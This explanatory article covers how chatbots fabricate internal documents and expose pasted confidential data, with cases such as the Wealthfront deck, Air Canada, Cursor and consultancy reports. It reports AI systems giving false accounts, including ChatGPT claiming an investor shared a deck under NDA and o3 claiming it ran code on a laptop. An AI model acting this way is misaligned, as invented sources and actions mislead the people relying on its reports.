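# Invented internal documents and exposed confidential data when firms use chatbots

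## Where a chatbot's answer comes from and where a pasted document goes

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Office workers use them to summarise, draft and check documents, which has caused two kinds of problem. A chatbot may describe or quote an internal company document that does not exist, and a real document that an employee gave to a chatbot may reach people who should not see it. Judging either case requires some knowledge of how the software produces text and what the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) does with the text it receives.

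Suppose a purchasing manager has a draft supply contract with a price of $41 per unit and a clause that lets either side leave on sixty days' notice. She pastes the whole draft into a chatbot and asks whether the notice period is normal.

### What happens when the model answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's completions are largely random, but after a great many sentences it gives "right", "around" or "back". Training produces this change by adjusting a large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, a little at a time. To answer a question, the model repeatedly predicts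 the next token and adds it to the text. Several continuations are usually plausible and the choice is partly random, so the manager could ask her question twice and get different answers.

Training and answering are separate operations. *SoftModel* (2026), a paper that proposes a different design, describes the usual one, in which developers update the weights during training and hold them constant in service. Training is over for the manager's version by the time she opens the chatbot. Answering her does not itself change the weights, so the model does not "learn" her contract on the spot.

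The chatbot can still discuss the contract because the contract is in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The window holds the pasted draft, any uploaded files, earlier turns of the conversation, search results, and instructions the provider added before the manager typed anything. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a supply contract fits easily. But accuracy falls as the window fills, so a model can get a detail wrong even when the correct text is in the window.

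The model handles each request separately, even though the conversation feels continuous to the manager. OpenAI's guide for software developers calls requests "independent and stateless." When the manager asks a second question, either the customer's software sends the earlier turns again or OpenAI's servers keep them and add them back. A contract pasted once can therefore pass through the model a dozen times. If a conversation outgrows the context window, some applications have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which may omit details.

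In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues compared giving a model a fact in its prompt with training the fact into its weights. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled, and asked a small open model about them. The model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact and 91% with it in the prompt, under lenient grading that accepted any answer containing the fact. The weights were the same both times. Putting facts into the weights took a separate round of training for each one, and the results were fragile. After twenty rounds, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if training had merely repeated each statement, and 46% if it had used varied examples. These percentages come from models of four to eight billion parameters and may not hold for large commercial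 ones, but the difference between supplying a fact and training on it still applies to them.

Some research methods, known as test-time training, do update a model while it is in use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys them. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that adjusts its own weights, which they tested by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. Neither describes what ChatGPT does with a pasted contract. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes further training on users' past conversations, which happens later and which users can refuse.

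### Four possible origins of a passage

Suppose the manager reads in the chatbot's answer that her draft lets either side leave on sixty days' notice, while her firm's own template gives ninety. The answer includes a replacement clause that matches, word for word, a model contract published on hundreds of websites. It also includes a warning that section 4.2 of the firm's Supplier Policy requires the legal department to approve any notice period under ninety days, but the firm has no Supplier Policy.

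The sixty days came from the user's own text. The ninety came from the template, which the software retrieved from a company drive the chatbot could search and placed in the context window before the model answered. The model reproduced the replacement clause from training text memorised in its weights, and it invented Section 4.2.

Anthropic's lesson for users lists three sources for an answer: training, what the user supplies and what the model looks up. Invented content has no source, because the model predicts a likely next token even when nothing in its weights or context window determines the true one. In a discussion of contracts, "section 4.2 of the Supplier Policy" is a likely phrase. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns users that Gemini can produce it. A fabricated document is a hallucination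 in which a model describes, quotes or cites a nonexistent document as if it were real.

Memorisation is more contested, at least in the wording. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the textbook. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that models are known to memorise some, but not all, of their training data, in the sense that they assign very high probability to particular sequences and can sometimes reproduce them. Both statements can be true, because the weights contain no file of sentences but can still be used to regenerate some of them. That possibility matters more to a firm worried about its text reappearing, and OpenAI's comparison with a teacher rather obscures it.

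A word-for-word match does not prove memorisation, either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a "parrot" prompt, which supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. ChatGPT repeated a piece of newly written prose as exactly as a line from *Star Trek* that was probably in its training data. In a larger test of an open model, with 3,000 passages of each kind, the success rates were equal because the model was copying from the prompt. A capable model can also guess short passages. On Wikipedia text, the same family of models completed ten-token passages it had never seen about a quarter as often as passages from its training data. So if the chatbot repeats the manager's own termination clause back to her, she still can't tell whether the clause was ever in a training set.

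A single sentence in a chatbot's answer can also mix material from different sources. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports studies in which models often ignored the text they were given when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The manager's sixty days could become thirty in the answer if thirty is more common in published contracts. Some products list the material behind a reply, which helps, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that ChatGPT's list of personal sources may omit some of what shaped the response.

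### Where the pasted contract can go

A consumer account is a personal account, free or paid, under the provider's terms for individuals. A business account is either a company workspace or access to a programming interface that lets a firm's own software call the model. Business accounts are covered by commercial terms, which normally exclude the customer's text from training by default.

The manager has used her personal account. Her contract goes first to the provider's servers, which must process it live to produce an answer. What happens to it after that depends on settings, the provider's practice, what she does next, or the law.

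The provider then normally stores the conversation in a log, which the user sees as chat history. Most of the other routes start from this log. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, the company stores conversations on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. How long a provider keeps them depends on the provider and the settings. OpenAI may keep a copy of even a "temporary" chat for a limited time for safety purposes, although the chat never appears in the history.

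People may read a document that a user pastes into a chatbot. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, rate the answers and suggest better ones. It detaches chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this does little to protect a contract that names the companies involved. Turning off the setting that saves activity stops review for improving Google's services, but not review for safety. OpenAI and Google both ask users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see.

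The manager's draft contract may also enter a training set. For personal accounts, this depends on a setting whose default differs between providers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on a chat if the user has given permission or if the chat is flagged for safety. Flagged chats can be used to train the models that enforce its usage rules. If the draft is selected, it will be used to train a later model and won't affect her present conversation. Part of it could appear in a stranger's answer only if that later model memorises it.

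The manager might also expose the document herself. If she wants a colleague's opinion, she might press "Share" and send him a link to a copy of the conversation. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone who has a link from a personal account can view the page, which can include uploaded files, and that access can't be limited to named people. A link made in a company workspace opens only for eligible members of that workspace. Deleting the link closes the page, but if the colleague has continued the conversation in his own account, his copy remains.

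Finally, a court or a government agency may demand the log. OpenAI (2026) explains how a party to a civil case can subpoena user data. The company says it will notify the user first where that is legally possible and appropriate, and it may object if the other side has not yet tried to get the material from the user directly. For law enforcement in the United States, OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses chat content. The numbers are small but rising. OpenAI reported 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the first half of 2026. These figures exclude civil subpoenas, which a supplier suing over the contract would use.

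### Account memory

A month later the manager asks the same chatbot to compare another supplier's offer, and the reply includes the $41 per unit she was previously quoted. The figure comes from account memory, a feature that carries information from one of a user's conversations to the next, and not from the model having learned her contract.

A chatbot's memory works through the context window. Anthropic describes Claude as writing a note in one conversation, which the software adds to the context at the start of the next. Anthropic calls this "written memory" to distinguish it from what is in the weights. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library and connected applications such as Gmail. OpenAI says that since April 2025 ChatGPT has also compiled memories from chat history in the background, without the user having to ask.

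Account memory supplies saved information only to the same user's chats. If a buyer at a rival firm asks about unit prices from his own account, the software does not put the manager's notes in his context window, so the chatbot cannot draw on them. Training, by contrast, can affect everyone who uses the later model, because they all use the same weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. Deleting a chat does not necessarily remove a memory saved from it, so a manager who deletes the conversation about the contract may still have the price saved in memory.

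### False text coming out, true text getting out

The Supplier Policy and the $41 price illustrate two different failures. The chatbot made up the policy, so no secret escaped, and the damage comes from somebody believing the text. The manager might hold up the contract for an approval that no rule requires, or an outsider might publish the "policy" as a leak. The price is real, and the risk is that it gets out, with the damage depending on who obtains it. That can happen even if the chatbot's answer was entirely correct or nobody read it.

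The chatbot's answer cannot establish whether the Supplier Policy exists or who has seen the price, and the firm also needs different evidence for each question. To find out whether the policy exists, the firm has to search its own records and ask the people who would have written it. To find out who has seen the price, it needs the account's settings, the list of active share links and whatever the provider will disclose about access to the log.

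## Fabricated documents: what they are and the cases on record

The purchasing manager's Supplier Policy is a fabricated document, because the chatbot cited it as existing and it does not. Some other errors look much the same on the screen. Suppose the firm did have a Supplier Policy, and section 4.2 required legal approval for notice periods under sixty days. An answer that gave the threshold as ninety would be a wrong summary of a real document. If the chatbot had made up the approval rule and attributed it to the firm's real travel policy, that would be a false citation of a real source. The manager could catch either mistake by opening the document. She can't check a fabricated document this way, and a failed search doesn't prove that it was fabricated, since she may lack access to the right folder.

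A forgery made on request also differs from a fabricated document. An employee who asks a chatbot to write a memo in the finance director's name gets what he asked for and knows that the director never wrote it. When a chatbot fabricates a document, the user has asked for something true and is the first person the answer misleads.

### The Wealthfront investor deck

Wealthfront is a Californian company that manages people's savings and investments through software. On 23 June 2025 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator (Wealthfront, 2025). A company files this document, called Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The announcement did not include a price or number of shares.

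Within days, a reporter at the news outlet Axios typed only "Wealthfront IPO background" into ChatGPT, using o3, then OpenAI's advanced reasoning model (Rosenberg, 2025, *The IPO deck of ChatGPT's dreams*). ChatGPT replied with a fairly full briefing that included figures for 2024 revenue, funded accounts and adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and other items the company chooses to exclude). It credited the figures to an internal investor deck (a slide presentation), which the reporter had not mentioned.

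When asked for more about this source, ChatGPT said it was an "IPO teach-in" deck of about 35 pages. It said Wealthfront's advisers had sent the deck in early May to existing shareholders and a few crossover funds, which invest in both private and listed companies, to gauge their interest. "One of those investors shared the PDF with me on background," ChatGPT wrote, adding that a standard non-disclosure agreement applied. It named two prominent investment banks as lead advisers but did not produce the deck, saying that would breach the agreement.

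Axios could not verify that the deck existed. The figures differed significantly from those already reported, and sources told Axios that the two banks were not advising on the listing. Wealthfront declined to comment. The briefing also contained genuine figures that news organisations such as Axios and Barron's had obtained earlier, so a reader who checked only those would have been reassured.

The reporter then pressed ChatGPT on how it had received a confidential file. It replied, "I don't have an inbox, relationships, or any way to receive confidential files," and called the passage about the deck "pure conjecture." This retraction is weak evidence because it came from the model that had produced the story, and chatbots sometimes withdraw true statements when users push hard enough. The story itself is better evidence, because ChatGPT cannot meet an investor or sign a non-disclosure agreement.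 Its account of how it got the deck was therefore false regardless of what Wealthfront had in its files. Wealthfront may well have shown investors a presentation that spring, as companies often do before listing, but nothing connects such a presentation to the pages, dates and figures that ChatGPT gave.

Wealthfront's real figures came out later, in the amended draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2025), dated 22 August. The draft lists Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan on its cover. It gives revenue of $308.9 million and adjusted EBITDA of $142.7 million for the fiscal year that ended on 31 January 2025, and more than 1.2 million funded clients at that date.

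Nobody outside Axios can compare these numbers with ChatGPT's or tell how far off its revenue figure was, because Axios withheld the invented figures and the names of the banks to keep them from spreading to future users of AI. If Axios's sources were right, and the banks did not change over the summer, ChatGPT named neither Goldman Sachs nor J.P. Morgan. Even with the figures, the comparison would be difficult, because an invented number can be mistaken for a real one measured differently. "2024 revenue" could mean Wealthfront's fiscal 2024, when it took in $216.7 million, or the calendar year, most of which falls in fiscal 2025. Wealthfront also counts clients, including each holder of a joint account separately, while ChatGPT counted accounts.

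### Company policies from support chatbots

Air Canada is probably the best-known example of a company bound by a policy its chatbot made up. An executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as a refund policy that didn't exist. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) differs slightly from that account.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the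 reduction, but did not get it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

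Air Canada had a real bereavement policy, and the chatbot misstated it. The chatbot may not have used a language model, and somebody may have typed the wrong rule into an older system. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Cursor case of April 2025 is a clearer example. Customers of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the American company Anysphere, found that switching computers logged them out, and one wrote to customer support. "Sam", an AI system, replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that Sam wrote that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature." Anysphere had no such policy. Sam did not name a document, but a customer would reasonably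 take its answer as a report of a written company rule.

The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. About three hours later, a company representative wrote that users could work on several machines and that the support bot had been wrong. The company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts. A co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised. The number of customers who left is not known.

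### Sources in consultants' reports

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references, which appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*.

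Two of the references were to books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with publisher, year and page numbers. Deloitte had cited one of them on five separate pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, although she had written a book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles. A third reference was to a law journal article by Carolyn Adams that also appeared not to exist. The fourth gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney in the journal and issue cited. According to the journalist, Carney's article argued against the kind of system Deloitte had cited it to support. Paoli (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

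Deloitte explained itself in a letter of 2 September, released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. Deloitte said that at the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running older OpenAI models to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, staff supplied the full source list, the draft citations and a style guide. They did not ask the software to find new sources. If Deloitte's account is right and its source list was sound, the software produced false references even though the correct ones were in its context window.

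Deloitte's statements about its own checking are hard to reconcile. In its September letter, it said trained staff had reviewed the output and caught some errors but not all. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed." Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had never mentioned generative AI as the cause, and demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. A party press release, the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), puts the whole contract at A$440,000, so the refund was about 22%. Deloitte corrected the references and stood by its findings.

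A month later, Fortune (2025) described a Deloitte report for a Canadian province's health department that cited made-up papers, some credited jointly to researchers who said they had never worked together.

In May 2026, a similar case came to light at EY, another of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. Its Canadian firm had published a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes, through which airlines and shops award points. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked the report's sources. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists a Gartner paper, a Forbes article and a McKinsey study that do not exist, along with many dead links. EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published.

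Sources give different figures for the share of false references in the EY report. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* gives 16 out of 27, or 59%, which agrees with the 60% in Stokel-Walker's *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports*. The magazine Information Age gives more than 70%. That figure may come from GPTZero's publicity, which called the report "72% AI-generated", but this seems to describe the text rather than its references. The lower count also needs some caution. GPTZero marks several references as hallucinated because their links return errors, and in one case it concedes that the article may have been removed. The company also has a product to sell, though an employee checked the software's results by hand.

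GPTZero found the title of the nonexistent McKinsey document, word for word, in a post published on a small financial technology site six months before EY's report. Whoever or whatever compiled EY's list had apparently copied an invented reference that was already on the web. GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, calls this a secondhand hallucination. A hurried checker might stop checking once a search finds a page that mentions the invented source.

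More such reports have since come to light. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, July 2026) described PwC reports on the Middle East with false footnotes, including a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, November 2026) covered an accusation that Accenture's research contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

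### Authorities in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier judgments to support their arguments, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check them. On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, a company tied to an alleged fraud network in Cambodia. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

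Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologised to the judge on 18 April. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the apology at length. The apology describes two compulsory training modules and an office manual that tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything." The lawyers on this motion had not followed the firm's AI policy, and a separate citation review also failed to catch the errors.

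The letter came with roughly 40 corrections across several filings, but not all of them involved fabricated documents. Many concerned wrong page or volume numbers, or quotations that did not appear in the real judgments cited, and Dietderich attributed some of the mistakes to manual error. The letter uses "hallucination" for misquoted authorities as well as invented ones. Above the Law estimates that the episode delayed the liquidators, who are trying to recover money for victims of the fraud, by a couple of weeks.

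According to the same site, researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued over a thousand court cases involving hallucinated material. Some end in penalties. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware ruling that imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations.

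### Invented facts from inside a company

Most of these inventions are books, articles and judgments, which outsiders can look up. Fabricated internal records, such as minutes, memos and call transcripts, appear less often in the public record, largely because of how people discover fabrications. GPTZero found the EY report by running more than 3,000 published consulting documents through its software. Nobody can do that with a memo that circulates inside one company, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often chatbots invent internal papers.

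A KPMG report on AI agents, published in October 2025, comes closer to an invented internal document than the other consultancy cases, because it described operations inside named organisations. It stated that the Swiss bank UBS ran AI agents for investment advice and risk management on a platform developed with Microsoft, and that Transport for London used agents to predict congestion. International Accounting Bulletin reports the responses that the Financial Times collected in June 2026. UBS called the description "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called another passage "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own "misleading". A spokesperson for the health service in Greater Manchester said its entry "doesn't really align" with the press release it seemed to be based on, which would make that entry a bad summary of a real document. KPMG took the report down. City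 AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* adds that only five of the report's 45 citations led accurately to real sources, again by GPTZero's count.

### Why detail and secrecy persuade

People tend to take specific detail as a sign of honesty. They have some reason to do so with human informants, because each detail a liar adds is another that the listener could check. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which predicts likely text. A likely investor deck has a page count, a date and a list of recipients, so the model can produce "about 35 pages" as easily as "a document".

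The invented details also tend to be close to the truth. Crawford does write about the rule of law. Blake Morgan, whom EY's report named as the author of the nonexistent Forbes article, has written for Forbes, and the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy" appears in a real Forbes piece from 2020. Someone who knows the field may therefore find the fabrication more believable than an outsider would. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Stokel-Walker that such systems are "just not built for truth" and are designed to persuade.

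When a document is supposed to be secret, readers can also excuse signs that would normally make them suspicious. A genuine leaked deck would have no copy on the web, its figures might well differ from the published ones, and the person who had it might refuse to hand it over. The deck ChatGPT described fit all of this. Wealthfront, the only party that could have denied the deck existed, was in the middle of a confidential filing and declined to comment. Crawford's books were easier to disprove because someone could ask her about them.

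### Harm to the firm named

When a company's own chatbot invents or misstates a rule, the company bears the consequences, as Air Canada and Anysphere did. The consequences are less clear for an outsider named in someone else's fabrication. UBS and the transport operators had to correct claims about their own businesses in a newspaper, and none of them reported a financial loss. McKinsey, Gartner and Forbes were credited with work that doesn't exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has had a more persistent problem. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, Josh Richman named five nonexistent people whom a single website had quoted as the group's experts within two months.

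The measurable losses so far have fallen mostly on those who relied on the inventions or put their names to them. Deloitte gave a refund, the lawyers were penalised, and Moffatt was out of pocket for his fares until the tribunal stepped in. But a false revenue figure for a company about to sell shares could do damage if investors believed it and the company felt unable to answer. The EY report shows how such a figure might spread. A Canberra Times article cited the report, more than 60 Australian newspapers carried that article, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all repeated material from the report when asked an ordinary question about loyalty fraud. If Axios had printed the invented Wealthfront numbers, even to debunk them, a chatbot could later have cited Axios, a reputable news site, as their source.

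## Why a model invents a document instead of saying it does not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and a Llama model from Meta gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles are plausible, but Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. The chatbots also gave three different wrong years, and one placed him at Harvard and another at MIT.

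Training text contains many dissertation titles that resemble one another, so a model can learn to produce similar ones. But nothing in the name "Adam Kalai" indicates which title is his, so the model can learn that only from text that states it, preferably several times.

Listed companies publish many investor decks, with much the same slide order and vocabulary, but an unpublished deck from a private company isn't in the training text. If a user asks for background on that company's listing, the model will likely write a briefing, and briefings contain revenue figures. Where the figure belongs, the model gives some probability to many different numbers, and the software picks one. Briefings also cite sources for their figures, so the model is likely to name one, and an investor deck is a likely choice. A statement that the figure isn't public would fit too, but people who lack the figures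 seldom write briefings, so the training text probably has fewer examples of such statements.

### A theorem about facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues state part of this argument as a theorem about base models. These models have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, known as post-training, turn a base model into an assistant.

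The proof starts with a task that is easier than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods, and sort it into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above a cut-off, which the authors set at one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. A model that wrote only true statements would give the false ones almost no probability, and would sort the pile well. So a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

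error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid replies ÷ false replies) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

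Suppose a model is asked for a person's birthday. There are 364 false replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 10% of an even mix of valid and false replies, and its calibration error δ is zero, it must give false answers at least 20% − 2/364 of the time, or about 19.5%.

Birthdays also follow no pattern. For such facts, the paper links the error rate to the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five statements in a large sample concerns a person the sample mentions only once, then about one in five of the next statements will concern somebody new. The facts seen once therefore give an estimate of how many facts the sample missed, and the model has to guess at those.

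If the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people it mentions only once, the singleton rate is 20%. The theorem subtracts two amounts from this rate. The first is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The second is an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which is 1.5 points when N, the number of statements, is 100 million. There is therefore at least a 99% probability that a perfectly calibrated model will answer falsely at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20.1%, so the lower limit is close to the best achievable. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the allowance grows to 11.8 points and the lower limit falls to 7.7%.

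The revenue figure in an unpublished deck has no mentions, so the theorem's reasoning applies to it. The theorem's exact numbers do not, because they assume that every wrong answer looks as likely as the right one. That is true of birthdays, but a model can infer a company's rough revenue from its age, staff and published figures. This may be why invented numbers are often believable.

### Objections to the statistical account

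The theorem applies to base models, but firms use chatbots that have been through post-training. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that these chatbots must hallucinate. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated, because it would no longer imitate its training text. Published data on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained one was not. The theorem explains how the tendency to hallucinate begins, but not why post-training fails to remove it.

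Another objection concerns the word "fact". *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the range of documents that the training data came from. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. By that standard, a correct guess at a private company's revenue would be a hallucination. The 2025 paper allows any set of statements to be classed as errors, including only those that are false. Its limit applies under either definition, provided that the training text is free of errors.

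Cleaning the errors out of training text would not be enough to stop hallucination, because the theorem shows that even a model trained on perfect text would make errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that more knowledge would not solve the problem either, since some questions have no answer that a model could find. It also argues that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer.

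### Why guessing pays

The way developers score chatbots explains why they don't decline to answer more often. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right is worth making. If the test deducts L points for each error, the expected score of a guess becomes p − (1 − p)L.

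| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Abstaining scores zero in every column. A guess has a better expected score only when p, the chance that it is right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. (The 2025 paper prints 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" might still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contains an invention.

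The revised version of the paper adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*). The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the main figure usually reported.

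The paper also tests a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The paper proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

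It is less certain that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. A provider can penalise errors in its own training whatever the public rankings reward, and three of the four authors worked at one, OpenAI, when they wrote the 2025 paper. They reply that developers use headline scores to decide which data, methods and models to keep, so the pressure to guess remains even where a separate hallucination test exists. That is plausible, but a count of grading schemes and one small experiment don't measure how much of the problem scoring causes.

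### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a cause of invented answers by tracing the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and tested their findings by suppressing or strengthening those features and checking how the output changed.

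This model declines to answer by default. A group of features that promotes "I can't answer" is active unless features that respond to familiar people and things switch it off. This happens when the model is asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so it answers, but not when it is asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin played chess.

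A model can give a wrong answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that other people had written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress a refusal, even though the model could not supply a correct title.

A company that is often in the news but has not published its accounts is in much the same position as Karpathy. This could be why o3 produced a briefing on Wealthfront when it might have declined for an obscure firm, but nobody has published a similar analysis of o3. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* cites a matching result by Ferrando and colleagues in a small Google model, also confirmed by intervention, though only in English. Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according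 to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a summary of the research. A suppressed refusal would explain why a model answered, but not why it claimed that an investor had handed over a PDF.

### Invented actions

That claim was about something the chatbot had supposedly done. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found many such claims when it tested o3 before the model's release in April 2025. *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025) gives an example in which o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. The model has no laptop, but it specified an M1 Pro chip, 32 gigabytes of memory and the operating system version, and added that no other heavy programs had been running. Transluce found similar inventions in two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini.

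Imitation of form explains these stories better than the theorem about rare facts does. Programmers who report a timing usually say which machine they used, and reporters who cite a confidential deck often say how they got it, so a model that copies their way of writing may copy these personal details too. The theorem explains little here because training text makes it clear that a chatbot has no laptop and no friends among investors, and a model should therefore be able to classify such statements correctly.

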